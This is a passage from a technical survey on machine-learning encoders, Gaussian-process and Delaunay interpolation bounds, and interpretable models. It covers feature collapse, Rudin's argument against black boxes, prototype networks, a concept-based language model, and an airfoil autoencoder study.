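A year later, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) applied the same constraint to deep kernel learning, which trains an encoder and a Gaussian process together. All three studies trained networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and then tested whether the networks were more uncertain about pictures of house numbers. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect separation. AUROC is the chance that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, so guessing scores 0.5.

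| Method | Measure | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | AUROC | 0.861 | 0.927 |
| SNGP | Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| Deep kernel learning (SV-DKL) | AUROC | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| Deep kernel learning (GPDNN) | AUROC | 0.876 | 0.958 |

Much of the gain from 0.498 to 0.959 may come from the network design rather than the constraint. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, while the constrained ones used a wide residual network, which scored 0.932 even with no constraint. The SNGP comparison is cleaner because only the normalisation changed, and there the gain was small. Normalisation improved SNGP's calibration more on corrupted photographs, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.175 to 0.090.

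DUQ's improvement came with a drop in accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ also trained poorly with a larger network and two other image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation.

None of these encoders compressed images nearly as much as the four-number encoder in the wing study. The 2021 paper warns that GPDNN's usual reduction to 25 numbers makes collapse more likely, and the model it recommends keeps 640. That model also uses a cap of 3, which does not keep α below 1, so the proof for residual blocks no longer gives a lower limit. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add that the layers that shrink the image break the condition anyway, and that nothing guarantees the resulting uncertainty. The 2026 paper *probly*, which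 describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, calls such an encoder only "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

### When the Gaussian process trains the encoder

Deep kernel learning may itself encourage collapse. It adjusts the encoder to make the training values as probable as possible under the Gaussian process, which amounts to minimising

½ log|K| + ½ yᵀK⁻¹y,

where y lists the training values and K holds the covariances between them, including an allowance for noise. The second term measures how badly the model fits the data. The first is a penalty for complexity, and it falls as the points become more correlated, which an encoder can achieve by moving them closer together.

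Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, proved that if training can also adjust the overall scale of K, the second term always ends up at N/2 for N training points. They concluded that training mostly reduces the first term, by correlating all the points and not just those that belong together. On a toy problem with 200 points, training produced a jagged curve that fitted worse than an ordinary network's.

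They also trained models to estimate people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. With ages standardised, training the encoder and Gaussian process jointly gave a typical error of 0.04 on the training photographs and 0.38 on new ones. When they froze an encoder trained with an ordinary head and fitted only the Gaussian process, the error on new photographs was 0.31, although it varied a lot over the three runs. Doubling the number of photographs per training step improved the jointly trained model's objective but made it assign much lower probability to the true ages of new people. Averaging over many sampled sets of network weights reduced the error on new photographs to 0.16.

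Wilson, who helped to develop deep kernel learning, disputes the explanation. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, show that the best scale itself depends on how well the model fits, so the data still oppose excessive correlation. Two training points with correlation ρ and no noise illustrate this. Once the scale is at its best value, the part of the objective that depends on ρ is

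½ log((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) if the values are 1 and 1, and
½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) if they are 1 and −1.

Minimising the objective pushes the first pair together and the second pair apart. Training therefore rewards merging inputs that have the same value, however different they are otherwise, rather than simply correlating all inputs. This reply weakens Ober and colleagues' explanation of the overfitting in their experiments, but does not provide another.

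This particular danger does not apply when an interpolant is fitted to an encoder that has finished training, because the interpolant then cannot influence the encoder. The closest parallel is the frozen encoder in the face study, which did comparatively well.

### Why four numbers can't preserve every distance

No training method could make the wing encoder meet the two-sided condition for all possible images. The left-hand side requires different inputs to have different latent points. A continuous function whose output has fewer dimensions than its input can't do this on an open region, which is one with room to move a little in every direction from any point.

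Mapping a square to a line shows the difficulty. A grid of points 0.01 apart on a square with sides of length 1 has about 10,000 points. The left-hand side requires their positions on the line to be at least 0.01 × L₁ apart, so together they need a length of about 100 × L₁. No two points of the square are more than 1.42 apart, so the right-hand side limits them to a length of 1.42 × L₂. Reducing the spacing to 0.001 raises the length needed to about 1,000 × L₁ but leaves the available length unchanged. A fine enough grid therefore will not fit, whatever L₁ and L₂ are.

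At every image, a smooth encoder from 16,384 pixels to four numbers has at least 16,380 independent directions in which a tiny change does not move the latent point, to a first approximation. Most of these changes produce meaningless speckle, and the encoder needs to preserve distances only among images of realistic wings. If a few design parameters determine a wing's outline, those images form a surface with only a few dimensions, and the two-sided condition may hold there. But having as many latent numbers as the surface has dimensions is not always enough. A circle is one-dimensional, yet any continuous map from a circle to a line sends some pair of opposite points to the same place.

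In the example with y = x₁ + 5x₂, the training data lie on the line x₂ = 0, and the encoder exactly preserves distances between points on that line. The input (0.5, 1) is off the line, where the condition gives no guarantee.

A simple way to rule out collapse is to append the raw input to the latent point, as one variant in *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) does. Two different inputs are then at least as far apart as they were originally. But for an interpolant on images, this would restore the 16,384 dimensions the encoder was meant to remove. Reversible networks have a similar drawback, because they can rule out collapse only by never reducing the number of dimensions.

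### Measuring distance through the decoder

An encoder can also mislead an interpolant without losing any information, since doubling one latent coordinate and halving it again in the decoder can change which training example is nearest. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, had already used the remedy that Syrota and colleagues later adopted, the length of the shortest decoded path. If J is the matrix of the decoder's rates of change at a latent point, a small step dz changes the decoded image by J·dz, so the length of a path γ(t) is

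∫ √(γ̇ᵀ JᵀJ γ̇) dt,

where γ̇ is the path's velocity.

Suppose the decoder preserves lengths and a training example is at (1, 0), a distance of 1 from the query at (0, 0). Doubling the first coordinate moves the example to (2, 0), but the new decoder halves every step along that axis, so the distance measured in the decoder's output is still 1. Distances measured this way don't depend on the choice of latent coordinates.

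Arvanitidis and colleagues tested their decoder-based distance by clustering handwritten digits without labels. They trained a variational autoencoder on 1,000 images of each digit and grouped the latent points with a standard algorithm. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the clusters matched the true digits with a score of 94.3% when they used this distance and 77.6% when they used straight-line distance. For 5, 6 and 9, the scores were 81.1% and 64.9%.

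Straight lines in the latent space are sometimes close to the shortest paths, as *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found for one type of network on photographs of faces and house numbers. Distances measured through the decoder can be misleading far from the training data, where the decoder is unreliable. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore made their model treat such regions as highly uncertain, which makes paths through them long. *Curveball Steering* (2026) averages the distance measure over several decoders to allow for uncertainty.

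Syrota and colleagues prove that such distances stay the same after retraining, but their proof requires a decoder that never produces the same output from two latent points, and a variational autoencoder may not meet this requirement. The method also doesn't suit every interpolant. Delaunay weights are computed from straight edges and flat simplices, so curved paths would require a different formula. Most importantly, no distance measure can separate (0.5, 0) from (0.5, 1), because the encoder maps both to the same latent point.

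### Reconstruction error as a second check

If the encoder belongs to an autoencoder, one check that takes little compute is to reconstruct the new input and measure the error. In the example, the decoder maps the latent point 0.5 to (0.5, 0), so the reconstruction of (0.5, 1) has an error of 1. This error is easy to detect because the autoencoder reconstructs every training example perfectly.

This check reliably catches an exact collapse. Two inputs with the same latent point have the same reconstruction, so the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their reconstruction errors, e + e′, when each error is measured as a distance. If their latent points differ,

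‖x − x′‖ ≤ e + e′ + G · ‖z − z′‖,

where G is the decoder's Lipschitz constant. A new input that is rebuilt well from a latent point close to a well-rebuilt training example must therefore resemble that example, provided that G is not too large.

An input that resembles a training example may not have a similar value. An engineer could bound the prediction error by multiplying the right-hand side of the inequality by the steepest slope of the true function. In the example, that slope is √26, or about 5.1, which gives a bound of 5.1 when the actual difference is 5. But an engineer who estimated the slope from the training data would get only 1, because x₂ never varies in them. The engineer could tell from the reconstruction error that the encoder lost something, but not how much the loss affects the prediction.

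A low reconstruction error also doesn't mean that an input is familiar. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly rebuild anomalies that lie far from the normal data. The autoencoder in the example would perfectly rebuild (1,000, 0), but an interpolant would at least show that this point is far outside the convex hull of the training points. A decoder with a large G is a harder case, because it can rebuild a very different image from a latent point right beside the training ones. Neither the reconstruction error nor the convex hull would then reveal the problem, although an engineer who compared the new image with the training images used for the prediction might still notice it.

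### Training the encoder to preserve geometry

Lee, O’Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Preserving Encoder/Decoder In Latent Generative Models*, train the encoder T on distances alone and add the decoder afterwards. The encoder minimises the average, over pairs of data points, of

[log((1 + ‖T(x) − T(x′)‖²) / (1 + ‖x − x′‖²))]².

This is zero if the distance between every two latent points equals the distance between the original data points. A variational autoencoder, by contrast, tries to fit all its latent points into a single bell-shaped cloud. If the data form separate clusters, some pairs that are far apart in the data must end up close together in the latent space.

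Their guarantee has two gaps even for familiar data. It covers most pairs but not all, and it uses a weaker condition than the two-sided one:

‖T(x) − T(x′)‖² ≥ α²‖x − x′‖² − (1 − α²),

with a matching upper limit, where α is between 0 and 1. If the average above is ε, the condition holds for more than 1 − ε/(4(log α)²) of pairs. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.8, that is about 95%. But the right-hand side of the condition is negative for any pair less than 0.75 apart, so even the pairs it covers may collapse completely if they start out that close.

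Both the average and the 95% refer to pairs drawn from the data distribution. In the example, all the data have x₂ = 0, so the encoder z = x₁ scores zero. This training can make an interpolant's choice of neighbours much more sensible for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't improve the choice for (0.5, 1).

### Proofs that allow for the lost information

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, accept that the encoder will merge different inputs and take all of them into account. They study systems that move from one state to the next, such as a robot, and want to prove that the system will reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. Several states can share a latent point and then move to different places, so their method predicts a set of possible next latent points instead of a single one:

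g(z) = all values of h(f(x)) for states x with h(x) = z,

where h is the encoder and f moves the system forward one step.

The same idea would fix the example. If x₂ can be anything from 0 to 1, the correct answer at the latent point 0.5 is the range from 0.5 to 5.5. Calculating this range requires knowing that x₂ can vary and having data in which it does.

To obtain a proof, Reed and colleagues divide the latent space into small regions. They enlarge the latent image of each unsafe area to be sure of covering it, and they shrink the goal so that only real goal states map to it. They then use a Gaussian process, with an extra input that stands for the lost information, to bound where each region can lead. If every possible path from a region reaches the goal safely, their theorem guarantees that every state in the stated domain that maps to that region will too, with a confidence of at least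 1 − δ, where δ was 0.00001 in the experiments. Unlike the guarantee of Lee and colleagues, this one covers rare states and states that share a latent point, but not states outside the domain.

In the largest test, a robot navigated around obstacles using 24 range readings. The encoder reduced these readings and the robot's position from 26 numbers to two, and the method verified about 48% of the latent space. Near an obstacle, one latent region contained the starting points of both safe and unsafe journeys. A method that predicted a single path for each latent point could have declared all of these journeys safe.

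An engineer with an ordinary image encoder would not meet the theorem's conditions. The encoder must be a convex function of its inputs, which limits what it can represent, and the user must know which states the system can reach. The error limits also require a bound on how fast the system's behaviour can change. Reed and colleagues allow users to estimate that bound from samples, but this raises the same difficulty as estimating L for an interpolant.

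## The case for building interpretable models instead

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions with serious effects on people's lives call for models that people can understand from the start. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

### Why an explanation must sometimes be wrong

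If a readable surrogate matched a black box on every input, it would compute the same function, and people could use it in place of the black box. A surrogate that still needs the black box must therefore differ from it on some inputs. Rudin adds that if the two agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a person who can't tell which ones are wrong has no reason to trust either model.

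The first step holds for a global surrogate but not for every local one. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear in a small region around almost any input, so a linear explanation can be correct there without describing the whole network. The second step is also too strong, because anyone who can query the black box can run it and the surrogate on the input in question and see whether they agree.

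That check can't show whether they agree for the same reason, and Rudin considers this the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the score, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

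Even if every post-hoc explanation were unreliable, the argument for giving up black boxes would still depend on interpretable models being able to do the job about as well.

### How well simple models predict

For re-arrest within two years, Rudin's evidence is a complete model in four lines:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
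3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had false positive and false negative rates similar to those of COMPAS, even though COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each entry, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

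A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the program keeps an extra rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the program can find the best one in under a minute by using theorems to rule out most of them.

The comparison with COMPAS provides little evidence about whether simple models can match deep networks. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation indicates a formula people could read if the company published it. The comparison does suggest that courts don't need a secret score.

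Two of her other cases are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions significantly.

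Rudin also expects such results because a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model, and if many different models predict almost equally well, a readable one is probably among them. This is a conjecture, and it is least convincing for images and speech, where she accepts that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal. A single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing on its own, so such data still need a learned representation.

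### Prototype networks

For images, Rudin's answer is to keep the encoder and make the steps after it readable. ProtoPNet, which she and her colleagues introduced, divides an image into a grid and gives each square a latent vector F. Each class has several prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind. One might stand for a sparrow's head and another for its throat. The network scores each prototype p by its best match anywhere in the image,

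score = max over squares of similarity(F, p),

and a final layer adds up the weighted scores for each class. The method also replaces every prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so a person can look at that patch.

Suppose a new bird scores 0.9 for the sparrow's head and 0.6 for its throat, with weights of 2 and 1. The sparrow class then scores 2.4, and the network predicts sparrow if every other class scores lower. Unlike in SimplEx, the comparison itself produces the prediction. But the similarity scores still depend on the encoder. If it gives gravel and a sparrow's throat nearly the same vector, the network will match them closely, and the reader can see that the match is odd but not why it happened.

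Prototypes also tend to become redundant, with several picking out the same part of the bird. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute this to neural collapse. Late in training, pushing the classes apart still improves a classifier's score, but preserving differences within a class does not. The latent vectors of each class therefore shrink towards their mean. Once they are all close to it, the mean is also the best position for every prototype of that class, so extra prototypes add no information.

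This explanation is plausible, but it goes beyond the original finding. Researchers first described neural collapse in the single vector that a network computes for a whole image just before its final layer. Jia and colleagues apply it to the vector at every square. Taken literally, this would mean that the vectors for a bird's head and the branch behind it are indistinguishable.

Their remedy, AMP, forces the prototypes u₁, …, u_K of each class to have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, so no two can coincide. The score for a class is

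Σ σₖ · max over squares of (uₖ · F)²,

where the weights σₖ are never negative. Training sets a weight to exactly zero if its prototype contributes too little. Each class starts with ten prototypes, and most bird images end up using three.

Keeping prototypes at right angles to each other doesn't ensure that each one matches a different body part. The vector (3, 4) has squared components of 9 and 16. If the axes turn by 45°, the squares become 24.5 and 0.5, but the total is still 25, so a score based on the total is the same for both sets of directions. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties, one for prototypes that respond over a wide area and one for different prototypes that respond in the same place.

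The table gives accuracy on 200 bird species and 196 car models, using the encoder ResNet50:

| Model | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| MGProto, the best earlier prototype network here | 86.6% | 90.5% |
| AMP | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| PMG, a specialised black box | 89.2% | 93.6% |

With each of four encoders, AMP was more accurate than the ordinary classifier but less accurate than PMG, trailing it by 0.3 to 0.8 points on birds and about 1.6 on cars. Removing the right-angle constraint lowered AMP's accuracy on birds to 85.2%. The score for how consistently each prototype picks out the same part of the bird also fell, from 76.8 to 65.0.

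Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, AMP's can't be copies of real patches, because AMP's prototypes are at right angles to each other and the vectors of real patches generally aren't. Each prototype is part of the computation, but the picture that illustrates it is chosen afterwards, by searching the training images for the patch that responds to it most strongly. In a study, 50 participants rated AMP's explanations as more varied and concise than those of two earlier prototype networks. These ratings don't measure whether the explanations would help anyone catch a mistake.

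### Equations in the latent space

Some scientific models use interpolation in making the prediction itself. Bonneville, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *GPLaSDI*, wanted to replace slow simulations of things that change over time, such as a wave whose starting height and width the user can set. An autoencoder compresses each moment of a simulation into five latent numbers, z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also rewards latent numbers that follow a simple equation,

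dz/dt = Az + b.

With five latent numbers, A and b contain 30 coefficients. All the simulations share one autoencoder, but each has its own coefficients. Gaussian processes estimate the coefficients for a new height and width from those of the simulations already run. The program then encodes the starting state, solves the equation with the estimated coefficients and decodes the result.

In a simplified version with one latent number, the equation might be dz/dt = −cz, with c = 1.0 for a wave of height 0.7 and c = 1.4 for one of height 0.9. Linear interpolation gives c = 1.2 at height 0.8, so after one unit of time z falls to e^(−1.2), or 30%, of its starting value. If c is uncertain by 0.1 either way, z falls to between 27% and 33%. GPLaSDI estimates its uncertainty similarly, by drawing 20 sets of coefficients and comparing the decoded results. It runs the next full simulation where the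 results vary most.

Chang and colleagues interpolate between neighbours in the latent space, where distances are partly arbitrary. GPLaSDI instead interpolates between physical settings, so an engineer can judge whether two cases are close.

| Problem | Simulations used | Worst error | Worst error of the comparison method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave in one dimension | 17 | under 5% | 5% | 206 times |
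| Wave in two dimensions | 18 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 6,949 times |
| Plasma instability | 16 | 6.1% | 7.4% | 4,906 times |
| Rising warm bubble | 20 | 6.2% | 8.3% | 99,744 times |

For the waves, the comparison method chose its simulations by checking predictions against the known physical equations, while for the other two problems it used an even grid. The speed-ups compare prediction with a full simulation on one processor core and exclude training and error estimates. With ten sets of coefficients, the first speed-up falls to about 20 times. The tests were also fairly easy, since the team began with simulations at the four corners of each range of settings and every test case lay within those ranges.

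The plasma problem is a real example of the encoder objection. At one pair of settings where Bonneville and colleagues had already run a simulation, the estimated uncertainty was zero but the error was 2.3%. The Gaussian processes measure uncertainty only in the coefficients, so the estimate leaves out errors from the encoder and decoder. They acknowledge this and suggest a Bayesian encoder and decoder as a fuller but computationally demanding solution.

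A person can inspect the 30 coefficients and see how they vary with the physical settings, but the five latent numbers have no names or units. Mixing or rescaling the latent numbers changes the coefficients but not the predictions or the eigenvalues of A. These eigenvalues give the rates at which the latent patterns grow, decay or oscillate, and are probably the most meaningful part of the model for an engineer to examine.

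### Networks made of interpolation functions

If the inputs are already physical quantities, a model may not need an encoder. *Interpolating Neural Network-Tensor Decomposition (INN-TD)* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) builds a network from the interpolation functions of the finite element method, a standard engineering technique that divides a region into small pieces. In the simplest case, the adjustable numbers are the function's values at fixed points, called nodes. If the values at x = 3 and x = 4 are 10 and 14, the prediction at 3.25 is 11. Each number affects the prediction only near its own node.

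A full grid of nodes would be impossible in many dimensions. With 20 nodes along each of ten axes, it would have about ten trillion. The parent method, *Interpolating neural network* (2024), avoids this with a tensor decomposition, which in its main form is a sum of products of one-dimensional functions:

f(x₁, …, x_d) ≈ Σₘ gₘ₁(x₁) · gₘ₂(x₂) · … · gₘ_d(x_d).

Ten such products need only 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000 node values. Guo and colleagues report higher accuracy, faster training and lower memory use for large physics problems.

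An engineer can plot every one-dimensional function in the model, which is impossible with the weights of an ordinary network. The engineer still has to read the plots carefully, because doubling one function in a product and halving another doesn't change the prediction, and terms can cancel. The node values don't have to come from training examples, so a prediction can't be traced to particular cases as a Delaunay prediction can. *Interpolating neural network* lists overfitting as a risk on some problems.

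Short sums of products also describe some things poorly, such as a moving sharp front. *Finite Element Neural Network Interpolation. Part II* (2024), which uses a related decomposition and calls it interpretable, notes the same limitation. An autoencoder can represent moving fronts with far fewer numbers, which is one reason GPLaSDI uses one despite the loss of transparency.

### Language models with named concepts

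Rudin's examples are small compared with a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August, tried her approach on a model with eight billion parameters, Steerling-8B. They set five conditions for an explanation:

1. The quantities it mentions are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. It correctly predicts what happens to the output when someone changes those quantities.
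3. The changes are of a kind that the model met in training.
4. People would agree with its description of each quantity.
5. The quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

LIME's altered copies can fail the third condition. Steerling-8B learns by filling in randomly hidden words, so hiding a word to test its importance gives the model a familiar kind of input.

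To meet the other conditions, the team first built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and automatically labelled its training text with them. The labels seem reasonable. In a pilot study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated the library's name for it 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for similar but wrong names.

The model's final latent vector is then a sum of three parts,

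h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder,

and the output layer is linear, so the score of every possible next word splits exactly into the same three parts. Unknown concepts are directions that the model learns without labels, and there are three times as many of them as known ones. Training rewards correct prediction of the labelled concepts. It also rewards unknown concepts that capture what the known ones miss without repeating them.

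After the main training, known and unknown concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the scores. A person can interpret less than that, because the unknown concepts have no names. If known concepts contribute 3.1 to a word's score, unknown ones 1.9 and the remainder 0.7, the measure gives 88%, but only 54% comes from named concepts. The layers that determine which concepts are active remain as opaque as any other encoder. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

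Naming the concepts did not guarantee control over the model either. When the team tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its hidden layers, roughly a third of the concepts never became active. Extra training on steering raised the combined score for relevance and fluency from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in a prompt had scored about the same (1.16) before that training.

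The table compares average benchmark scores with those of open models from 2023 to early 2025:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training and 26% below it afterwards. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive because the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation. We can't attribute the gap to interpretability alone, since the models also differ in data and design. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses came from too little mathematics and code in its training text and from hiding too many words at once.

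The team also trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the layer harms performance only slightly and that the harm does not grow with scale. These results are hard to extrapolate because the concept layer makes up 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The smallest models were therefore at an unusual disadvantage, which makes the fitted curves improve unusually fast. For ordinary next-word models, the curves imply that unlimited training would bring the loss down to 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it, which is an implausibly large benefit from a constraint. Comparing Steerling-8B with an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same text without the concept layer would measure the layer's effect directly.

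### What this camp concedes

Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computation, expertise and time to build, and that companies may earn less from them. She also sees uses for black boxes and post-hoc methods. A black box can show how much accuracy is achievable, and a saliency map can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores. She describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images instead of the medical content, and says even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. Madsen and colleagues go further and use a post-hoc method, Integrated Gradients, to measure the importance of input words, though with a hidden word as the baseline.

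Rudin does not accept that matching a model's outputs is enough to explain it, and would call most surrogates "summaries of predictions". She also rejects the assumption that a black box must be more accurate, and suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which whoever deploys a black box must prove that no such model exists. Hardly anyone could prove that, so the rule would nearly ban black boxes for those decisions.

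Rudin's weaker proposal is to make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Chang and colleagues do something similar when they test interpolants alongside a network's head. But if the interpolant is equally accurate, Rudin's argument is a reason to use it to make the predictions. An interpolant that only runs alongside the head fails the first of Madsen and colleagues' conditions, because it plays no part in the head's computation. Replacing the head with the interpolant would meet that condition for the step from latent point to prediction, though the encoder would remain a black box.

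## Whether a failed error bound reveals a failed encoder: the airfoil study

Chang and colleagues tested their method on images of airfoils. The Delaunay bound held on one set of images and failed on another, which they attributed to the encoder putting many of the new images in the wrong place in the latent space. On this view, the failed bound is "a feature not a bug", because it reveals a fault in an earlier step. But a bound can also fail because the true function is rough, some of the known values are wrong, or the bound was never a strict limit.

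### The images and the autoencoder

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. A University of Illinois database holds the outlines of about 1,600 airfoils, with uses ranging from model aircraft to jets and wind turbines. Liu, Li and Lu turned these outlines into filled-in greyscale pictures in *CNN for Airfoil*, an online repository of data and code. Each picture shows an airfoil at some angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, and comes with a lift-to-drag ratio.

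Chang and colleagues used 6,837 of these pictures. They held back 668 as a test set and 616 as a validation set to compare models before the final test, leaving 5,553 for training.

The encoder passes each picture through three convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in the picture. Pooling steps between them shrink the picture by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Ordinary layers then reduce the result to two, four, six or eight numbers, and the decoder reverses the process. Training lasted up to 100 passes through the data but stopped early if validation results had not improved for ten passes.

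For each number of latent dimensions, the team trained autoencoders on 10% to 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10%. They then predicted the lift-to-drag ratio from the latent points with the three interpolants and with a network of rectified linear units. Errors and bounds are relative, so an error of 0.2 means 20%.

### A bound computed from the corners of one simplex

For a point inside the convex hull, the Delaunay bound in this study is

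(γ̂/2) · h² + (√d · γ̂ · k / 2σ̂) · h²,

where d and k are as in the bound given earlier, h is the greatest width of a simplex, and σ̂ is the average singular value instead of the smallest. In place of γ, Chang and colleagues use an estimate, γ̂, which they compute by comparing the values at three corners of the simplex at a time and taking the largest result. The steepest slope L enters only outside the hull, where they add L times the distance to the hull. They acknowledge that the true error can exceed this relaxed bound.

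The corner values don't determine how fast the slope changes, because a linear function always fits the d + 1 values exactly. Suppose a triangle has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all with the value 10. The differences between the corner values are zero, so γ̂ and the bound are also zero. But the true function could be 10 + 20xy, which equals 10 at every corner and 11.2 at (0.2, 0.3).

The opposite error is also possible. If the true function is the plane 10 + 4x + 10y, the interpolant is exact. But the value falls by 4 from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises by 10 from (0, 0) to (0, 1), so comparing these three points shows a change of slope and gives a bound above zero.

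In practice, the bound mostly measures how much the neighbours' ratios differ. This is useful because a prediction from five training images with similar ratios deserves more trust than one from five with very different ratios. But when the neighbours have similar ratios and the new wing's ratio differs from all of them, the bound will be close to zero and wrong. Either a misplaced image or a bump in the true function would cause this.

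### Choosing the number of latent dimensions

Chang and colleagues first used the interpolants to choose how many numbers the encoder should produce. The usual check, reconstruction error on the validation pictures, did not help because it was about 0.0001 for every size they tried. If this is the average squared difference per pixel, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, it is equivalent to getting fewer than two of the 16,384 pixels completely wrong.

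Reconstruction is a poor guide to prediction in general. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) finds that training to reconstruct handwritten digits arranges them differently in the latent space than training to predict how much ink each contains. The best latent space size also depends on the task. In *Extracting latent representations from X-ray spectra* (2025), going from 8 to 16 latent numbers improved predictions of physical quantities by about 5%, but clustering the spectra worked better with fewer.

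Interpolation can be used to judge how well a latent space supports prediction. Gillette's *Measuring the Interpolation Quality of Trained Neural Networks* describes an earlier version of this idea, the Delaunay loss, which grows as a trained network's outputs move away from those of a Delaunay interpolant. Gillette's project tested the loss on datasets with up to 50 dimensions and tens of thousands of points. In January 2021, Gillette and Chang presented it at a computer vision conference as a way to assess the dimension of a latent space.

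The Delaunay loss compares two predictions, so an engineer can compute it for new images whose true values are unknown. But if the network predicts 0 and the interpolant predicts 0.5, the loss rises regardless of which is right. The airfoil study uses a stricter criterion, which measures the interpolant's error from the true value and compares it with the interpolant's error bound.

The Delaunay bound failed badly with two latent dimensions. Errors were about three times as high as with more dimensions, and they did not fall as the team added training pictures. Lower bounds even tended to go with higher errors. With four, six and eight dimensions, the bounds held with few exceptions, and at four dimensions the errors fell to the order of 0.01 when the team used all the training pictures. Chang and colleagues, who did not try three dimensions, concluded that four was probably the best choice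 because it was the smallest number for which the bounds appeared to hold.

An engineer could have ruled out a two-dimensional latent space from the errors alone. The bounds add a hint about the cause, because low bounds with high errors mean that the neighbours agreed with each other but not with the new wing. Chang and colleagues suggest that two numbers can't represent all the important features of an airfoil. But the decoder rebuilt the pictures about as well from two numbers as from eight, so any missing features must have been too small to change many pixels.

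The two numbers may also have held the information but arranged it badly. An encoder could line up the airfoils along one axis in any order and use the other axis for the angle of attack. A decoder can learn that arrangement, but an airfoil with a ratio of 80 might then sit between two with ratios of 20 and 30, and an interpolant would predict about 25 for it. Extra dimensions give the encoder more room to put airfoils with similar ratios side by side.

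If the encoder has lost information, it needs more latent numbers, whereas a bad arrangement calls for different training. *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume* (2024), for example, trains an autoencoder to pack its latent points into as little volume as possible while capping the decoder's Lipschitz constant. The study's analogy is a flat sheet of paper, which takes up less room in a box than a curved one.

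Measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, could show which remedy is needed. In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) call finding the number of dimensions needed for prediction a "largely unsolved problem". They look for the smallest latent space that preserves the mutual information between the input and the quantity to predict. Mutual information stays the same if an encoder rearranges the latent points without merging any. If two latent numbers carried as much information about the lift-to-drag ratio as four, the fault would lie in how the encoder arranged the points. Gulati and colleagues also found that standard estimators of mutual information systematically overstate the number of dimensions needed, and they designed a new one to avoid this.

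### Results on the test set

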